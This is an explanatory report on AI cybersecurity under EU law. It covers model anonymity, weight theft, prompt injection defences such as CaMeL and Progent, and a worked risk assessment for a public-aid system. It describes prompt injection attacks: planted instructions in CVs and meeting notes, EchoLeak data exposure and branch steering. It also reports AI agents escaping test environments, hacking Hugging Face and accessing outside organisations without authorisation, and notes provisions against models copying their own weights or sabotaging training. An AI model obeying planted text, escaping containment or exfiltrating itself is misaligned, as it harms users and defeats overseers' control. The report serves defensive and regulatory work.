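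The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view that December. In Opinion 28/2024, requested by Ireland's authority, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

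The Board lists evidence an authority should look for, including how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model held up against membership inference, inversion and attempts to make it repeat its training data. The context also matters, since a model on a public website faces more attackers than one that only a few employees can reach. If the documentation doesn't support the claim of anonymity, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

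The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant" and doesn't prescribe a test. An average accuracy close to 50% would be poor evidence, for the reasons above. The CV company would have a better case with a low true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, a stated ε, and extraction attempts by testers who had full access to the model. If the evidence is insufficient, the GDPR still applies to the model, and the company needs a legal basis for each further use of it.

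### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the exact model without sending it millions of queries. The thief can run it without the owner's filters or monitoring and train away its refusal to help with dangerous requests. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act addresses weight theft in Article 55 instead of Article 15.

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike Article 15(5), Article 55 does not list attacks.

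A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to protect their models from unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft throughout development and use.

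Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders and "other expected threat actors", given what the model can do now and may be able to do later. The Code does not explicitly require a defence against foreign intelligence services, but a company that has accused foreign competitors of copying its models would find it hard to argue that it expects no interest from states.

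The Code refers providers to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The report describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security. The Code's minimum is close to the third level, which should stop criminal groups and insiders. The fifth level should withstand the most capable states, and RAND expected that reaching it would take years of further work and help from governments.

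| Aim | Measures in the Code |
|---|---|
| Secure the company's network | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, limits on removable media, regular software updates |
| Protect stored weights | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, strong encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
| Protect weights in use | Access only for named people and programs, checks of these permissions at least every six months, code reviews, limits on output rates |
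| Guard against insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering in training data |
| Verify the protection | Outside reviews, red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws, constant monitoring for intrusions |

Limiting output rates works because model weights take up so much space. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in about 17 minutes. If the servers can send out only one megabyte per second, copying it takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

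The Code's insider threats include the models themselves. Signatories must plan for a model that tries to copy its own weights elsewhere or sabotage its training, and the isolated environments are meant to prevent this.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but must justify the choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This gives the AI Office something more definite to check than a promise of "adequate" security. If someone steals the weights, the signatory must send a first report within five days of learning of the theft.

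The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than an existing model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense if the danger lies in the model's abilities, since a thief would gain little. But as open models improve, the exemption will cover more commercial models, including some whose weights may contain memorised personal data. The listed measures mainly protect the files that hold the weights, and none is aimed at customers who copy a model through its answers, as Anthropic says the three Chinese companies did.

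### Who signed, and what the AI Office has asked

Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter alone. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were not on the list. Most of the listed companies probably have no model with systemic risk, so the security commitments don't affect them. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these obligations.

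For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Companies that did not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in another way that they do.

The obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market when the obligations began have until August 2027 to comply.

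The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Theft was one of the main subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

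The reference to AI was topical because, that summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the AI Office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had warned on 11 September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

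Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction*. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the doubt concerns models that escape during testing. A model under test may still fall under the Act's exemption for development. This argument is weaker under the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, because its security commitments cover the whole life of a model, including the isolated environments in which companies run it before release.

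## A document that gives orders: prompt injection in AI assistants

In 2025, researchers found a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads a user's emails, chats and files to answer questions and draft text. Attackers who want a model's secrets usually have to send it questions, but EchoLeak could have exposed a company's internal documents to an outsider without an account.

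### The EchoLeak flaw

The data at risk included chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files within an organisation, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces EchoLeak's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-32711), which helps explain the high score: an attacker needed no privileges, and the user did not have to click on anything. The entry rates the possible harm as high for confidentiality, low for integrity and nil for availability.

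Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published the entry on 11 June. Field Effect reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on a Norton user forum, states that no users were affected. That is harder to establish, because outsiders cannot inspect Microsoft's server logs.

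EchoLeak was a prompt injection attack, in which someone places text in a model's input that the model treats as instructions, against the system's intended use. The attacker can type the instructions into the system (direct prompt injection) or put them in something the system reads, such as an email or a web page (indirect prompt injection). For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to recommend an interview. The attack is possible because a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow.

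### Why the database cure does not work

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows that Microsoft classified EchoLeak as an injection flaw, a category that also includes a well-known attack on databases. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can write text that the database executes as part of it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave a slot for the visitor's text, which the database treats as data.

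A language model has no separate slot for data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. That text includes both the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the real instructions, but these measures only make the attack less likely to work. Blocking suspicious phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword them.

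David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can limit the harm the model does, but a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

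Developers of AI assistants have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Three months later, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Filtering out such attacks is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI trains its models to resist these attacks and designs its systems to limit what a successful one can do.

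Defences that rely on the model alone have failed under determined testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who adapted to twelve published defences defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich present CaMeL, a system built on the assumption that outside text can fool a model. CaMeL restricts what can happen next.

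CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives outside text. The quarantined model processes that text but cannot use tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes how Debenedetti and colleagues found and closed a gap in this design.

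In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program. The program finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
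2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the extraction steps, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns the address and the name.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities. Because the address came from the notes, its tags show that it may be unreliable.
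4. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule written in ordinary code. The policy for sending email might allow only trusted recipients.
5. If the address is not on the trusted list, the assistant can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose the notes contain a planted instruction to delete the user's files. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for deleting files, and the program contains no step that deletes them. Willison's design already had this protection.

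The data was still unprotected, so a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would run as planned but send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL's tags and policies address this because the interpreter tracks that the address came from an untrusted source, however convincing it looks.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

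Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with instructions planted in some of the material. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

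Other teams found greater drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) both reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, and again no attack succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that one agent divides among several others. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking.

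| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original result | 77%, compared with 84% undefended |
| AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| AgentDojo, *AgentSys* | 29.97% |
| AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 21.6 percentage points fewer than undefended, on average; 13.4 fewer for the two strongest models |
| Computer operation, Foerster and colleagues | At most 57% of what leading models achieve undefended |

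Part of the difference between 77% and 30% on the same benchmark may come from the setup. The privileged model has to write code for data it never sees, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. Each team also had an interest in the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues were testing their own system, while *SecureClaw* and *AgentSys* present competing designs. Providers should therefore measure how much the design reduces performance on their own tasks before accepting or rejecting it.

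Some of these drawbacks are unavoidable, because CaMeL has to plan before it reads. If a user asks it to carry out whatever an email requests, the privileged model cannot write the program, since the necessary steps are in untrusted text. Operating a computer is also difficult, because the plan has to allow for every pop-up or error message that might appear. In work by Foerster and colleagues, such plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo.

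### What the separation leaves open

CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps to the plan, but the text can still influence the values the plan uses. This makes CaMeL less useful for a CV sorter, because the quarantined model has to read each CV and return a score, and an applicant who plants an instruction may still get a higher score. The company could score each CV separately and accept only a number from 0 to 100, so that planted text could not expose other applicants' data or lower their scores. It would still need another defence against inflated scores, such as a recruiter who checks the top-ranked CVs.

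Attackers can also influence which branch of a plan the system follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If a plan includes a step for closing a cookie notice, an attacker may be able to disguise something else on the screen as one. The attacker can do this with ordinary page content or with an altered image similar to the adversarial examples that fool road-sign classifiers. Checking the screen with a second model helps but does not guarantee protection.

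A further weakness appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' data. One agent read the database, and another passed the summary to the third as part of a request. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, including an instruction planted in the database, so it also sent the data to an outside address.

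The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, keeps the request and the outside data in separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack tests for each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with separate protection, or 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. A provider that buys several agents, each with its own security certificate, would therefore still have to test them together.

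The guarantee also depends on correct labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such systems, that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value marked as trusted. But systems of this kind normally mark whatever the user types as trusted. If a recruiter copies a paragraph from a CV into the request, the privileged model reads the applicant's text as if the recruiter had written it.

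### Least privilege and human confirmation

Providers can limit the harm from prompt injection without adopting CaMeL. The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, gives each part of a system only the access it needs. David C recommends a simple version for language models, in which a model's privileges drop to a person's level while it processes text from that person. An applicant can't open other people's CVs or send emails from the company's account, so the model that reads the applicant's CV should not be able to either.

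Progent, another 2025 system, applies the principle by checking each tool call against a set of rules. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, and the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such attack, on a weak model, and warn that a stronger attacker might do better.

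The method worked much less well for coding agents, which write free-form commands instead of choosing from a list of tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to such agents and found no clear improvement in security. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Usefulness scores fell by 64 to 75% on three of the four models for which they were measured. A CaMeL-style control reduced usefulness less but also left the attack rate roughly unchanged. *INFUSE* tested adapted versions rather than the original systems, but its results suggest that least privilege is easier to enforce if a developer gives the agent a few narrow tools.

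*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper that makes this a general rule, recommending designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. The CV company could follow this advice without losing much, since its software has only one job.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL so that software can verify a plan before it runs. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) places the check in the core of the operating system. The agent has to go through the operating system to start a program or open a connection, so the check can block these actions however an attacker has worded the instruction.

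Many designs also have a person confirm risky actions. OpenAI's browser agent requests confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. A related safeguard stops an agent from leaking a user's data through the web addresses it opens, though OpenAI says this does not make a page's content trustworthy.

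Confirmation works only if people read the requests. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations, and Willison worries that people who see constant requests will approve everything. A recruiter who confirms 300 harmless steps a day will probably also confirm a harmful one. The CV company should therefore reserve confirmation for a few serious actions, such as sending applicants' data outside the company, and show exactly what would be sent and to whom.

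### What a provider can show

A provider can document how a system is designed more convincingly than it can document that the model behaves well. It can list every source of outside text, every tool the system can use and the rule that governs each tool. An inspector can then read the rules and try to get around them. The provider can also log tool calls, which David C recommends because failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining their method.

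Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have tested most design-level defences on fixed sets of attacks, the method that made many model-based defences look strong until attackers adapted to them. A rule written in ordinary code is probably harder to bypass than a model's judgement, but few independent teams have tried to bypass one.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A provider who reported only the first figure would understate the risk to a system that anyone can email repeatedly.

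### An attack missing from the legal list

Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not mention prompt injection. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before the term appeared in 2022. But the Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in 2024, so the attack's novelty only partly explains the omission.

Copilot is not a high-risk system when people use it for ordinary office work, so Article 15 would not normally apply to a flaw like EchoLeak. It would apply to a similar assistant that a provider sells for ranking job applicants. That provider could try to fit prompt injection under one of the attacks that Article 15(5) names.

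| Item in Article 15(5) | Why it might cover prompt injection | Why the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants harmful text in data the system uses | The Act refers only to training data |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | The text is an input designed to cause a mistake | The model may read the text correctly and then obey it |
| Confidentiality attacks | EchoLeak could have exposed private documents | Many injections change an action or a ranking without leaking anything |
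| Model flaws | The model cannot separate instructions from data | The term has no settled meaning |

The general resilience requirement at the start of Article 15(5) fits much better, because an applicant who plants an instruction in a CV is an unauthorised third party trying to alter the system's output. The attack is also now clearly foreseeable. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

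Direct prompt injection is harder to classify when the attacker is the customer. An employer who types instructions into its own CV sorter to make it break its rules is not clearly an unauthorised third party, but an applicant who does the same through a chat window on the employer's website probably is.

The Act does not mention prompt injection, but the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, does. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), published for comment in May, defines both direct and indirect prompt injection as attempts to influence a system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". The provider's description of the intended use is therefore important. An assistant that makes to-do lists can safely process an email asking for a reply by Friday, but it should not forward files because an email tells it to.

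The draft also widens the definition of data poisoning to include data that a system retrieves while running. A planted document could therefore count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The provider could not choose a defence from the label alone, because cleaning the training data does not stop an instruction in an email that the system reads later.

Threats to generative models have their own clause, 10.6, after the clauses on the five items in Article 15(5). For each of those five, CEN-CENELEC set out separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Clause 10.6 is not divided this way, although prompt injection needs all five kinds of measure at least as much as the older attacks do. The draft may still change.

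Lists of attacks therefore become outdated, even when experts write them, as had already happened with ENISA's 2021 catalogue. The general requirement of resilience covers prompt injection without amendment, but gives developers little guidance.

A threat model based on access stays useful longer than one based on known techniques. In 2021, a developer could already have asked who could write text that the system would read, and what the system could do after reading it. The answers would have been a reason not to give email and file access to a model that reads strangers' CVs. The developer could not have tested for prompt injection before anyone had described it, and would have had to add those tests later, as part of the regular review that Article 9 now requires.

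## Working through the procedure: a system that awards public aid

Two recent procedures for developers also start with finding out who can reach a system and what they could do with that access. One is CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026). The other, a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), uses an automatic system for granting public aid as an example.

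AESIA wrote the guide with companies and authorities in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme for trying out the AI Act's requirements. The guide has no legal force, and AESIA plans to revise it as standards and Commission guidelines appear. It is for systems in advanced development, roughly from when a prototype works in realistic conditions. By then a developer has usually chosen the data and the model, so a company that wants security by design should read the guide well before that stage.

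### Where the draft standard stands

The public enquiry on the draft closed in mid-July 2026. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July, and the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 14 July as the closing date. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027.

The published text of prEN 18282 may differ little from the draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC may skip the formal vote on an AI standard after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. The Lithuanian page still lists a formal vote as a later stage, so it is unclear whether prEN 18282 will skip the vote.

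The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published text becomes a harmonised standard only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the AI Act and submitted its reference to the Official Journal. From then on, following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers, though authorities can rebut that presumption. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then show in some other way that their security is appropriate.

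EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard published in support of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It was published in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and the Commission's review takes about as long as it did for EN 18286, providers could rely on the new standard from around April, seven or eight months before Article 15 applies to uses such as granting aid.

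The draft covers only AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks. Article 15 also covers servers, accounts and networks, so a provider has to look elsewhere for rules on those. According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the draft offers no guarantee "against all possible attacks".

National standards bodies sell the full text, from €149.80 at DIN. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions, so it gives the order of the steps but not the detailed requirements. The walk-through below follows that order and takes its recommendations from AESIA's guide. The indented entries are illustrations with made-up details and figures, not AESIA's text.

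### Circumstances and assets

In AESIA's example, a small company develops the aid system. Public administrations, from central government down to town halls, run it and can install it on their own servers. The company trained the model on ten years of anonymised decisions to grant or refuse aid, which central government supplied. Applicants enter their own details as numbers or as choices from fixed lists.

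The European Commission treats systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance as high-risk. Its example is a system that analyses claims for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. A provider therefore has to comply with Article 15 even if an official makes the final decision.

The draft starts with circumstances and assets. It defines circumstances as short-term conditions that affect a risk, and a system's environment as the long-term factors around it. The town hall's server room is part of the environment, and the rush before an application deadline is a circumstance.

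AESIA recommends an inventory of assets, an inventory of actors, and a matrix of who has access to what. The company's assets include its training and test data, the model, software libraries, development tools and documentation. Its actors include data scientists, developers, project managers and salespeople. AESIA also considers employees to be unauthorised third parties when they act outside their role. The Act's wording doesn't settle whether Article 15(5) covers insiders, but on AESIA's reading it does.

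People in a small company often have several roles. The matrix shows, for example, whether the same employee can alter the training data and approve the finished model. AESIA's example company shares the matrix on its internal wiki. This is practical, but an intruder could also use it to choose which account to steal, so the company should restrict access to that page.

The asset is version 3 of the trained model. Two data scientists can change it, and system administrators at every town hall that installs it can copy it. Applicants, and anyone who files on their behalf, can send it inputs. Forty percent of applications arrive in the last week before the deadline, when case handlers have the least time to check them.

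Without this exercise, the company might have overlooked the town halls' administrators, because they work for its customers. Their access matters later, when the company decides how much its testers should know.

AESIA also advises the company to deliver the system in containers, packages of software that run the same way on any server. This prevents errors caused by differences between the company's computers and the town halls'. But identical copies share the same weaknesses, so someone could experiment with aid applications in one town and use the results in another, and neither town would notice the pattern.

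### Vulnerabilities

The company next looks for weaknesses in these assets. AESIA's tables list vulnerabilities and controls for poisoning, attacks through a model's inputs, and flaws in the model or its integration. Several entries, such as a model that is easy to poison, also appear in ENISA's 2021 catalogue. AESIA warns that its lists are not exhaustive and expects each provider to extend them to suit the system.

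AESIA advises providers to look for flaws in a model by researching the known defects of its family, such as random forests or convolutional networks. The company should do this, but the research would not reveal weaknesses that come from the company's own data. To find those, it could change one answer at a time in test applications and see which changes turn a refusal into a grant.

The model is vulnerable because it gives weight to an optional question, "months at current address". The answer has no bearing on entitlement, and no document confirms it. In the training data, applicants who answered the question received aid more often than those who left it blank.

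This vulnerability is AI-specific under the replacement test proposed by Nolte and colleagues, because a set of rules based on the legal conditions for aid would ignore the question. An applicant who lies about income, however, could wrongly obtain aid just as easily under such rules. The draft standard doesn't cover this ordinary benefit fraud, but the town hall still has to deal with it, for instance by checking tax records.

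The company in AESIA's example sensibly lists membership inference as a relevant vulnerability even though its data is anonymised, since someone might use the model to find out whether a particular person had applied for aid. If a test showed that an attacker could recognise individuals, the company would also have to ask whether the data was ever anonymous in the legal sense.

### Threats

A vulnerability becomes a concern when somebody has a reason and an opportunity to exploit it. The draft covers threats in a separate clause, with sections linking them to vulnerabilities and measures. For each combination of actor, asset and vulnerability, AESIA recommends naming who is responsible, who must approve the work, and whom to consult or inform.

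One threat is a paid adviser who files applications for many clients and compares the results to learn which optional answers lead to a grant. The adviser then gives those answers, whether or not they are true. The goal is to cause wrong decisions, so this is an attack on integrity. The adviser has black-box knowledge of the system, gets access through the public application form in any town, and exploits the address question.

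This threat fits the draft's definition of model evasion better than its definition of an adversarial example. Model evasion covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. An adversarial example is an input with a "small perturbation", such as an image with slightly altered pixels, and changing a blank answer to "60 months" is not obviously a small change. A company that searched only for small changes could miss the adviser.

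AESIA's list of threats is wider than the one in Article 15(5). It includes denial of service, supply-chain attacks, and side-channel attacks, which extract information from physical signs such as power consumption or response times. In the English version, "investment attacks" means inversion attacks, since the Spanish word *inversión* can mean either "investment" or "inversion".

### Which risks are relevant

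The company then decides which threats need action. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as the potential loss or disruption from an incident, combined with the incident's probability, and a note refers to harm to an organisation. The AI Act, however, is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that used only the draft's definition might record the adviser's scheme as a financial loss for the town hall and rate it as minor.

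AESIA tells providers to start from the risks to rights and freedoms in their general risk plan, and to connect each risk to vulnerabilities and controls. If the town has a fixed aid budget, every wrongful grant leaves an entitled household without aid.

Advisers file 2,000 of the 20,000 applications a year, and about 1,200 of those 2,000 deserve refusal. If advisers can turn 5% of those refusals into grants, about 60 entitled households miss out. The risk is therefore relevant and requires measures.

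The 5% is a guess, and the company should replace it with a measured figure after testing. The guess is still useful because it shows what the decision depends on. If advisers filed only 20 applications a year, the company might reasonably prioritize something else.

The company should also record the threats it sets aside.

> Prompt injection is not relevant to version 3 because the system accepts only numbers and fixed choices, and contains no language model. The evidence is the architecture diagram and the fact that the form rejected free text in every field. This decision should be reopened if anyone adds a free-text box, document uploads or a chat assistant.

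An inspector can check this reason in a few minutes. "No known attacks on aid systems" would be a much weaker reason, because it could stop being true without the company noticing. The last line of the entry matters most, since a town hall might well ask for a chat assistant in the next version.

Side-channel attacks need a different argument, because the servers are outside the company's control. Someone who can attach measuring equipment to a town hall's server could probably copy the model from it directly. The company could therefore accept the risk from power measurements, but it would still have to protect the stored model.

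### Measures under each of the five verbs

The draft sorts most of its measures by the five verbs in Article 15(5). It defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of attacks over time. That definition supports reading "control for" as limiting whatever harm remains.

AESIA organises its advice by vulnerability instead of by verb, so the table matches each recommendation to the verb it fits best. The last column covers the adviser.

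| Verb | AESIA's recommendation | Entry for the aid system |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Clean up inputs, reject values outside the expected range, train on adversarial examples | Remove the address question from the model's inputs and retrain |
| Detect | Keep a history of inputs and raise an alarm when some are extremely similar | Flag any account that files more than 5 near-identical applications in a week |
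| Respond | Log the alert, notify staff, block or slow down the source | Send flagged applications to a case handler within 2 working days; never refuse them automatically |
| Resolve | Apply all the security measures again to every update | Correct the model, repeat the tests, send the new version to every town hall and recheck affected grants |
| Control | Display indicators with alarm thresholds | Have a case handler check 1 in 20 grants, chosen at random |

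Removing the question is the easiest of these measures and the most effective against this trick. The other four are still necessary because the model may depend on other irrelevant answers that nobody has found.

Some of AESIA's general recommendations could harm the people the system is for. AESIA suggests limiting the number of queries from each user, device or internet address, and blocking suspicious sources. But dozens of honest applicants may share one address in a public library, and a charity may file hundreds of applications for people who cannot use a computer. Under the entry in the table, flagged cases therefore go to a person, and nobody is blocked.

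The same problem arises with protection against poisoning. AESIA recommends looking for outliers in the training data, for example with a Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. If the average household has 2.5 members and the standard deviation is 1.5, a family of nine has a Z-score of

(9 − 2.5) / 1.5 ≈ 4.3.

A common rule removes everything above 3, so the model would never learn from families of this size, who may need aid most. AESIA warns about this and tells providers to check first whether the data follow a normal distribution, and to find out why a value is unusual before deleting it.

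Other recommendations may not work. The example company uses feature denoising against attempts to obtain aid with manipulated inputs. Researchers developed this technique for image-recognition networks, and it is hard to see how it would help with a form with twenty answers, where a small difference in income can decide the case. AESIA also recommends defensive distillation, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated in 2016. Its controls for backdoors are code scans, which cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights, and penetration tests, which may miss the input that triggers it.

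A provider that copied these entries into its own documentation would therefore have a complete table that includes some ineffective controls, and could find out which ones work only by running the tests.

### Tests and acceptance criteria

The draft has sections on testing a system's resistance to poisoning and to adversarial attacks, and on testing for leaks of confidential information and exploitable flaws. It also has a section on red-teaming that combines several attacks, and one on the events in a system's life that trigger new tests. In AESIA's example, one team develops the model and a second team attacks every new version, using automated tests that it updates as researchers publish new attacks.

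AESIA does not suggest a pass mark, so the company has to choose one.

> The test uses a random sample of 1,000 applications that should have been refused. Testers know the application form but not the model. They get up to 20 attempts on each application and may change only answers that no document confirms. The system passes if these changes lead it to grant aid in no more than 4 of the 1,000 cases.

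The company wants to show that the trick works on fewer than 1% of such applications. It can be 95% confident of this if no more than 4 of the 1,000 become grants. A result just under 10 isn't enough, because if the testers succeeded with 8, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%.

That confidence applies only to attackers with the same skill, knowledge and number of attempts as the testers. The draft has a separate section on assumptions about what the attacker knows, and the inventory of assets helps to set them. It shows that administrators in every town hall can copy the model. One of them could pass a copy to an adviser, who could then search for weaknesses without sending any applications. The company should therefore run a second test in which the testers have a copy of the model and unlimited attempts.

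The example company uses differential privacy against membership inference and expands its dataset with noisy copies of records. But AESIA's example gives no value for ε, which measures the strength of the privacy guarantee, and noisy copies do not provide such a guarantee by themselves. The company would have to calculate ε for its training procedure. To test confidentiality, it should also measure how many people an attacker could correctly identify as being in the training data while wrongly identifying very few others.

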